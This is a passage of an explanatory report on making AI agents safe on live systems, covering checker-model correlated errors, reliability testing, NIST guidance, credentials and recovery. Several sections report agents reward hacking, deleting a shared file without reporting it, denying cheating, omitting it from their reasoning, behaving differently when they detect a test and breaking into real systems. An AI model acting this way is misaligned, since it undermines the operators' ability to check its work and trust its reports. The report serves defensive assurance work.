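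A company might use a second model to check an agent's actions, since this is cheaper than waking an engineer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

FA stands for false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the shop agent and its checker each accept 10% of false claims such as "this table is only a temporary copy". If their errors were independent, both would accept such a claim 1% of the time.

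Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. At these correlations, the shop's two models would both be wrong 4.2% of the time if they came from the same family and 3.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Switching to a checker from another family therefore helps, but a same-family checker with half the error rate would help slightly more, lowering the figure to 2.9%. In the experiments, which used 15 models, pairing different families made little difference to false agreement. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

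More checkers add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

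A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more correlated errors. People's errors seem to be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. This is a reason to prefer a human approver for the most dangerous actions, as long as that person is paying attention.

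These studies tested answers, judgements, forecasts and code, not approvals of actions on live systems, so their exact figures may not apply to agents. However, Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together.

A checker can also fail because it has the same incomplete information as the agent. In many of the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had never seen the hazard, so a checker that read only the agent's trace would probably have missed it too. Conventional code that counts the rows a statement would delete might be more useful than a second model's review, because it adds a fact that neither model had.

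### The dispute over whether agents need new assurance

Some people regard agent failures as ordinary failures of access control and backup, as Amazon did with the AWS outage. Shared databases, overly broad tokens and backups that are deleted along with the original would also be dangerous with a careless engineer or a faulty script. Avoiding all three is already good operations practice, so a company that followed it would prevent most of the damage without any new theory of agents.

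Others argue that assurance for agents needs new kinds of evidence because agents decide what to do at run time and text they read can redirect them. An owner can read a script and see which of its permissions it will use, but nobody can do this for an agent. An agent may also try another route when an action is blocked, whereas most scripts would stop with an error.

One way to compare these positions is to examine the 72 incidents in which Wang and colleagues found harm outside research and testing. The last two columns of the table below assess what ordinary practice could have done about each root cause.

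| Root cause | Incidents | What ordinary practice offers | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Separate environments, narrow credentials, backups | Whether the agent picks the right target among those it may change |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Approval and limits for high-impact steps | Whether the approver can see what the step will affect |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Narrow credentials | Whether the agent misuses permissions it needs |
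| Instruction disregard | 7 | Permissions that enforce the rule | Whether the agent follows rules that permissions can't express |
| Untrusted instruction | 2 | Narrow credentials, filters on outside text | Whether hostile text can redirect permitted actions |
| Other causes | 9 | Varies | Varies |

The case for ordinary practice is strong. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 incidents, and engineers have long had controls for both. The replications also support it, because harm almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the hazard from the environment. Redirection by text, a major part of the argument for new evidence, caused only 2 incidents, though this number could grow if attackers take more interest.

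The agent's own choices are a stronger reason to require new assurance evidence. Goal overreach and disregard of instructions caused 17 incidents, and the PocketOS deletion shows how such choices combine with ordinary weaknesses. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but a conventional script would not have searched an unrelated file for a token. Pan and colleagues find a similar mixture in the cybersecurity tests that reached real systems, which they attribute to the combination of a technical path out of the test environment, a failure to stop at its boundary, unauthorised actions and weak oversight.

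Ordinary practice is therefore probably the right place to start, but it doesn't fully show an owner whether the controls are sufficient. In Wang and colleagues' study, checks on tool calls worked much less well when the incident took a different form. Backups can't recover leaked data or unsend an email. Some permissions are both necessary and dangerous. If the shop agent needs to edit a configuration file that contains both the connection limit and the switch for the fraud check, its credential can't ensure that it changes only the limit. The argument for new kinds of assurance is most convincing here, because the shop needs evidence about how the agent uses that permission.

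### NIST's guidance and planned overlays

*COSAiS Use Cases* describes NIST's existing security controls as a foundation for managing AI risks "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". But the concept paper for the same project, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software".

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* that incidents in which agents act outside their instructions confirm the importance of traditional cybersecurity, but also raise new issues because agents act autonomously and the most advanced have strong hacking skills. The document's ten voluntary practices include checking that monitoring works and strengthening containment before an agent resumes activity. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable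 agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

NIST's main guidance on secure development covers how producers build and maintain software. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, last updated in April 2026, lists version 1.1 as final, along with a companion document that adds practices for developing AI models. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from December 2025, adds a practice for robust and reliable updates. A vendor that followed all of this might produce an agent with fewer security flaws, but the shop would still need evidence about which commands the agent will choose to run.

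The planned control overlays are more directly relevant. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular technology. NIST proposed five for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. It planned to draft them one at a time and publish the first for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

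As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the two agent overlays only as proposed use cases. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has also begun a series on identity and authorisation for agents, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). For now, the shop would have to adapt the general controls itself, and the overlays will be voluntary even when NIST finishes them.

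## Testing an agent before deployment and what the results prove

The shop has to test its agent to find out which commands it will choose, because NIST's overlays don't contain that information. The most direct way is to run the agent through simulated incidents on the staging copy before it has any access to the live system. Testers usually summarise the results as an average success rate, which is a poor basis for granting access.

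### Average success and repeated success

Suppose two agents each resolve 90% of simulated incidents. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every kind of incident. The predictable one always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on a tenth, such as expired security certificates. The operator can work around the predictable agent's weakness by sending certificate problems to an engineer. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which could fail on any incident.

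A measure called pass^k distinguishes the two. It is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed:

pass^k = p^k

Here p is the success rate per attempt. For several tasks, testers calculate p^k for each task and average the results. The erratic agent succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time, because 0.9^8 is 0.43. The predictable agent scores 90% however large k is.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The erratic agent's pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a developer who can discard seven bad patches and keep the good one, but not the shop, which can't discard a command that has already deleted orders.

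Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how repeatable an agent's results are with outcome consistency:

C = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score is therefore 0 for a task the agent passes half the time and 1 for a task that always ends the same way. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the predictable agent scores 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

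### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, presented their study at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service tasks in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

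Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. They then calculated twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds and order of actions, and in cost | Little improvement |
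| Robustness | Whether success rates hold up under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models already scored near the maximum on faults and formats; the latest made modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures | Confidence matches success rates noticeably better; it separates successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
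| Safety | How often the agent breaks set constraints, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

The overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models had become much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

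Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order could matter a great deal to the shop. If an agent deletes a table before backing it up, rather than after, the data is lost.

The mixed result on confidence matters because the shop might let its agent act alone when it reports at least 80% confidence and call an engineer otherwise. This rule works only if the agent is less confident when it is about to fail. An agent can estimate its average success rate correctly and still be unable to predict which attempts will fail.

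Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They calculate it separately as:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. Even this separate score can hide serious violations, because an agent that destroys the orders table in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. An owner would need to see the serious violations listed on their own.

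The study is a limited guide to other agents. It used one harness per benchmark, and another AI model judged the safety violations. It also ran the models at their least random setting where possible, which may make them look more reliable than they would be in a product. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

Five runs per task are enough to compare models but not to approve one for production. An agent that fails one attempt in ten would still pass all five runs 59% of the time. The shop would need many more runs of each incident, particularly where a failure could destroy data.

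### Agents that cheat on tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It might find the answer online, tamper with the program that scores it, or reach the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for other models as 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

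In one scenario, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The shop agent could easily do something similar if a full disk caused an incident.

The choice of model matters far more here than in the ROGUE-AI replications, where it explained only 2% of the variation in harm. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including some much weaker on this measure, and cheating is a different failure from missing a hazard. Small differences in the ranking may be due to chance, since the likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

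Cheating can greatly inflate a success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 traces from 22 models working on 23 hacking exercises. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating.

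Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for the five models tested, which have since been replaced by newer ones. The tasks were hacking exercises, where models may be more likely to take shortcuts than in routine maintenance.

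The shop should therefore count a simulated incident as a success only if checkouts work again and nothing changed that shouldn't have. A script could compare the database, the configuration and the fraud check before and after each run. Someone would also have to read a sample of traces, because a script finds only the kinds of damage its author thought of.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent goes through a long test without a single harmful action. If it causes harm with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent, its chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be, the shop looks for the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

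(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So n clean actions show, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with a higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being that low.

At the shop agent's 200 actions a day, each claim translates into a length of test.

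| Claim about harmful actions | Clean actions needed | Time at 200 a day | Harm the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 73 harmful actions a year |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 7 harmful actions a year |
| Less than a 10% chance of any in a year | 2.1 million | 28 years | 1 harmful action in about 9.5 years |

The second row might be enough for needless restarts, but the shop would want something like the last row for a catastrophic action, such as deleting all the orders and their backups. A 10% chance over a year's 73,000 actions corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 693,000, and three times 693,000 is about 2.1 million.

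These figures assume that no harmful action occurs during the test. If one does, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 actions instead of 30,000. The shop would probably want to fix the cause, but that would change the agent, so the earlier record would no longer count in full. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the program.

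### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

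Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method work. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

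The shop's target is much less demanding than an aircraft's, and the shop can test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If a simulated action takes 30 seconds and the shop runs 100 copies at once, it can test 2.1 million actions in about a week.

The 28 years are therefore not an absolute barrier, but the shop would need a huge number of realistic incidents and a reliable way to check the result of every action. It may have had only a few hundred real incidents to copy. Millions of simulated actions based on them would provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a new kind of incident.

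Littlewood and Strigini look at clean records in a different way. They use Bayesian statistics, which combine the evidence from a test with what someone believed beforehand. An observer who starts with no view at all about the failure rate, and then sees a clean period of length t₀, should expect a further clean period of length t with this probability:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after any period without a catastrophic action, this observer would give the agent a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. If the shop agent went 150 days without a catastrophic action, the observer would give it only a 29% chance of getting through the next year. The agent would need nine years without one to raise that chance to 90%.

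People usually have some view of a system before testing it, and a favourable one can shorten the test. But Littlewood and Strigini show that this view has to be very strong. If engineers want a typical time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand, they must already believe the system meets that target before the test begins, because the test adds almost no evidence.

A system can be designed so that its safety depends less on the software being reliable. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. A shop can likewise give its agent a credential that can't delete orders. It would then need much less evidence about how often the agent tries to delete them.

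### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some researchers have tried to make better use of what engineers know before a test through conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a small piece of prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes one version, which combines an assessor's confidence that a program contains no faults with a record of failure-free operation to predict how the program will perform.

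Suppose the shop is confident to a degree θ that its agent cannot delete the orders table at all. If it is wrong, the agent deletes the table with some unknown probability q on each action. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m actions are also clean is:

P = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The shop then picks the q that makes this chance as low as possible. The worst value lies somewhere in the middle, because a high q would probably have shown up in the test and a very low one would do little harm in the coming year. With 30,000 clean actions and 73,000 to come, the results are:

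| Confidence before the test that deletion is impossible | Chance of a clean year without any test | Chance of a clean year after 30,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 50% | at least 73% |
| 90% | at least 90% | at least 96% |

These are far better than the 29% for an observer with no prior view, and they need only 150 days of testing. But most of the improvement comes from the prior belief, so the shop has to justify that belief. It can hardly justify it for a language model, which might produce almost any command. The belief is easier to defend for a credential, which engineers can inspect and test.

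Assessors can also start from other beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) calculates the lowest chance of future failure-free operation across a collection of possible prior beliefs. These methods only partly answer Littlewood and Strigini, because they show what follows from a belief without giving a reason to hold it.

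### Testing with hazards

The shop can learn much more from each test by choosing difficult situations on purpose. Most actions on an ordinary day carry little risk. Harm usually needs a hazard, such as a test script that secretly points to the live database. If harm almost never happens without one, then:

harm rate = rate of meeting a hazard × rate of harm when a hazard is present

If the agent met a hazard once in 1,000 actions and caused harm in 25% of those cases, it would cause harm once in 4,000 actions, or every 20 days at 200 actions a day. The hazard and harm rates are illustrative, though 25% falls within the 18% to 33% range from the ROGUE-AI replications.

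A random sample of 30,000 ordinary actions would contain only about 30 hazards. If the shop instead puts a hazard into every test, 400 tests are enough to estimate the 25% rate to within about four percentage points. The ROGUE-AI replications could be a reusable starting set for these tests.

Testing on hazards saves even more work once the agent has improved. Suppose it handles 300 hazards without causing harm. By the 3/n rule, it causes harm in fewer than 1% of the hazards it meets. With one hazard in every 1,000 actions, its harm rate is below 1 in 100,000 actions, which would take 300,000 ordinary actions to show. Supporting the claim that the agent has less than a 10% chance of causing harm in a year would take about 2,100 hazard tests without harm, compared with 2.1 million ordinary actions.

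Reliability engineers do something similar when they test a machine under unusual stress to make it fail sooner. Pan and colleagues list several ways to apply this to AI, including heavier use, injected errors, hostile inputs and harsher environments. For the shop agent, useful stresses might be a misleading log entry, a backup that silently failed, or a database command that times out halfway through.

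The weak point is how often the agent meets hazards in live work, which hazard tests can't measure. If it meets a hazard once in 100 actions instead of once in 1,000, the same agent causes harm every two days. The shop could estimate this rate from old incident records, but they would leave out hazards that nobody noticed. For example, Lemkin would not have listed his shared database as a hazard.

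The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without a known hazard. In the ROGUE-AI study, one model caused harm in 1 of 549 control sessions. That is far below the rate with hazards, but almost all of the shop's work resembles the control sessions, so harm at even a very low background rate could add up to more than the hazards cause. The shop still needs to test the agent on a long run of ordinary incidents as well as on hazards.

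### Independent actions and realistic incidents

The 3/n rule treats each action as independent evidence, but an agent's actions come in groups. If it misreads a log at the start of an incident, every later action may rest on the same mistake. The shop can mostly avoid this problem by counting whole incidents instead of actions. If 30,000 actions make up 1,500 separate incidents, the bound becomes 3 in 1,500, which still allows about seven bad incidents a year.

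Repeating the same incidents causes a bigger problem. The shop might get its 30,000 actions by writing 50 simulated incidents and running each one 30 times. The repeats would show how much the agent's behavior varies on those 50. But if harm depends mainly on the type of incident, the shop has tested only 50 types, and up to about 6% of all types could still be dangerous. New incidents would add more evidence than further repeats.

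*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be related. It also states that in a realistic test, each case must be as likely to occur as it is in real operation. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

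A vendor's test results don't carry over directly to the shop. In the Princeton study, merely rewording the instructions lowered some models' success rates, and engineers at the shop will describe incidents in their own words, often in a hurry.

Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat nearly always cheated too, and the effect lasted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

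If the shop agent reads notes from earlier incidents, one note that recommends switching off the fraud check could lead to the same mistake in many later incidents. A test that starts each run with empty notes would never reveal this problem. The shop should test the agent with the notes it will have in production, including some bad ones.

### Changes to the model

A 28-year test is meaningless if the model changes every few months. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The shop can't add the old version's clean record to the new one's as if they were the same agent, although the new version may well be safer. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

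It might argue that earlier upgrades went well, so the next one should too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If someone starts with no view about how often a method succeeds and then sees it succeed n times out of n, the chance of success next time is:

P = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After four safe upgrades, this comes to 83%, which is some reassurance but nowhere near enough to skip testing the fifth. Hazard tests are particularly useful here because the shop can repeat a few thousand of them after each upgrade much more easily than millions of ordinary actions.

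### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations rely on the agent behaving the same way on the live system. It might not if it detects that it is in a test. For example, the staging database may have "test" in its name, contain customers called John Smith 1 to John Smith 500, and receive no new orders for hours.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record is weaker evidence that it is safe in production. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never causes harm in those. Only the other 10% are informative, so 30,000 clean actions count as 3,000, and the upper bound on its rate of harmful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the record provides no evidence about its behaviour in production.

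Recognising a test could also make an agent behave worse. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them it was a simulation. A shop that saw an agent behave recklessly on its staging copy couldn't be sure the agent would be equally reckless with real orders, but it would be unwise to assume the agent would be more careful.

Evidence also suggests that agents respond to what they read about how their work will be judged. The strictest prompt in Kouremetis's study reduced cheating by about three-quarters, but it both explained the rules and threatened a penalty, so it is unclear which made the difference. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, while nearly every agent copied one marked as accepted. An agent might therefore behave well in a test that mentions a strict reviewer and less well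 after deployment, when nothing in its instructions suggests that anyone will check its work.

Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it recognised the test. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a model might also leave out that it recognised a test.

The shop can check whether the agent behaves differently when it sees signs of a test by running the same incident in two versions that differ only in those signs. One would have the usual staging names and invented customers, and the other realistic names, data and traffic. If the agent causes harm more often in the realistic version, the shop should discard the rate from the ordinary tests. If the rates match, the shop has some evidence that these signs don't matter, but the agent may still respond to others that the engineers overlooked. Evidence from live use avoids this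 problem, but the shop can collect it only by giving the agent some access to production.

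## Restricting permissions and making actions reversible

If the shop can't be sure that its agent will behave in production as it did in tests, it can argue that the damage will stay below a stated limit whatever the agent does, instead of arguing that the agent rarely causes harm. For example, the shop might claim that the agent can't cause it to lose more than 125 orders.

Engineers can support this kind of claim with ordinary tests of which operations the agent's credential allows and how much data they can restore. They don't have to start again when the vendor updates the model, because the claim doesn't depend on the model. In a passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and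 risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

The figure of 125 orders comes from a worst case in which the agent destroys the order database and nobody notices at first:

orders at risk = r × (g + d)

Here r is the number of orders per hour, g is the age in hours of the newest backup when the damage happens, and d is the number of hours until someone notices and stops taking orders. Suppose the shop takes 60 orders an hour, copies every change to a separate backup within five minutes, and notices the damage within two hours. Then 60 × (1/12 + 2) = 125 orders. Most of these orders arrived after the damage, and engineers might be able to rebuild them from payment records.

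The formula doesn't include the probability that the agent makes a mistake, but it depends on monitoring. If the agent corrupts the database and nobody notices for a week, about 10,000 orders are at risk. The limit covers only lost orders, so the shop needs separate limits for money and leaked data.

### The agent's identity and credentials

To limit what an agent can do, an operator must first know which requests come from it. People often give agents their own passwords and keys, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity. The agent can then do everything that person can do. If the shop's night engineer can drop the orders table, so can an agent that uses the engineer's account. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, add that no one can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in any log. They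 work for a company that builds controls for agents, but the point doesn't depend on its product.

Engineers from six companies, including Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, drafted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically proves the identifier belongs to it. Every credential must have an expiry time, preferably a short one. A key with no expiry time works for anyone who finds it until someone cancels it, whereas the credentials in Oswal and Cadeddu's system last for minutes.

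The draft also says the language model must never have access to the credentials. In the shop's case, the harness would add the credential to each request after the model wrote the tool call. A prompt injection could then not make the model reveal the credential, although it could still make the agent use it.

An agent that acts for a particular person can receive that person's authority without their password. The draft relies on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another:

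1. The shop's engineer signs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent has requested.
2. The server issues a one-time code to the agent.
3. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The order system checks the token, which identifies both the agent and the engineer, before it allows a request.

At three in the morning there may be no engineer to do this. The agent can instead get a token in its own name, but the shop should decide beforehand who is responsible for what the agent does. If the agent needs more access during an incident, the server can send a request to an engineer's phone. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click on "allow" in the agent's own interface as authorisation, because permission has to come from the server. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

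Even a short-lived token may allow more than a task requires. A transaction token ties permission to one transaction and its details, so nobody can use a token for a $20 refund to pay out $200.

### Identity standards in late 2026

Most of these parts already exist, but no standards body has finished a standard that puts them together for agents. NIST considers OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a system for issuing identities to running programs, ready to use. It describes transaction tokens as still developing and says work on giving consumers' agents their own credentials is in its early phases.

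By September 2026, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own. The new draft is still a work in progress. According to the June minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the editors argued that AI is software, that nobody is starting from scratch, and that no single technology will be enough.

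The July version of the draft assumes that someone has already translated the agent's task into a list of permissions, and puts the method for doing so outside its scope. The task "minimise downtime" doesn't imply any particular list, so the shop's engineers would have to write one and justify it.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by NIST's Galluzzo (2026). The talk described a demonstration project as planned. In November, NCCoE was still seeking comments to help settle the project's scope, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

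*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that companies responding to an earlier NIST consultation broadly agreed that the agency's existing identity guidelines are a foundation but don't fully cover agents. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The shop can start using short-lived credentials today, but it can't yet show an auditor that its agent meets a finished standard.

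### Separation, delay and recovery

Credentials limit which operations the agent can attempt. Several other mechanisms limit how much damage an allowed operation does, or let engineers undo it.

The first measure is to separate staging from production. The shop should put the two databases on different servers and give the agent a staging credential that the production server rejects, so that a clean-up command sent to production by mistake will fail. Giving the databases different names isn't enough if one credential opens both.

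A transaction groups several database statements so that they take effect together or not at all. Until the program commits the transaction, it can roll it back, which undoes all the statements. Kaya and colleagues tested whether a rollback restores a table dropped inside a transaction. It did in PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before a drop, so the rollback could not restore the table. A company that moved from PostgreSQL to MySQL could therefore lose this safeguard without changing any of its agent's code.

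Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after someone deletes it. The database ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, which is too short for a shop that notices the deletion two hours later. The shop could choose a much longer delay for anything its agent deletes, such as the 48 hours that Railway now applies.

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Cassandra, another database, takes one automatically before it drops or empties a table, but not before it deletes or changes individual rows.

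Backups cover more kinds of mistakes. With a full copy and a continuous log of later changes, engineers can restore a database to the moment just before an error. The agent's credential must not give access to the copy or the log, since the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club database also deleted its automated backups. The shop could keep them in a separate cloud account that the agent can't log in to. Configuration files are small, so the shop can save the old version before each change.

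### The database-damage study

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published a study of how much such measures limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules before running the main experiments.

The first part used scripts, with no AI model, to make 22 kinds of mistake, such as dropping the orders table, on four database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). The researchers marked certain rows as protected and counted them as permanently lost if they were still missing or altered after the engine's own recovery methods had run.

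Between 15 and 18 of the mistakes caused permanent loss on each engine with default settings and no backup, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but it doesn't measure what a busy shop would lose, because no customers placed orders between the backup and the mistake. SQLite's backup was a plain copy of the file, so a real shop would have lost everything written since the copy. Recovery on MySQL and MariaDB left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

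The researchers then reran the same mistakes from a least-privilege account, set up following each vendor's guidance. The account could read, add, change and delete rows but could not drop tables or alter their structure. They compared this with a filter that blocked statements matching a list of dangerous patterns. Each case in the table is one mistake on one engine. SQLite is missing because it has no user accounts.

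| Kind of mistake | Cases | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Running a staging clean-up on live data | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The filter's results make it look more effective than it is, because the same people wrote both the filter and the mistakes it was tested on, in the same week. In the last row, the restricted account had permission to edit both staging and live data, so nothing flagged the clean-up as a mistake.

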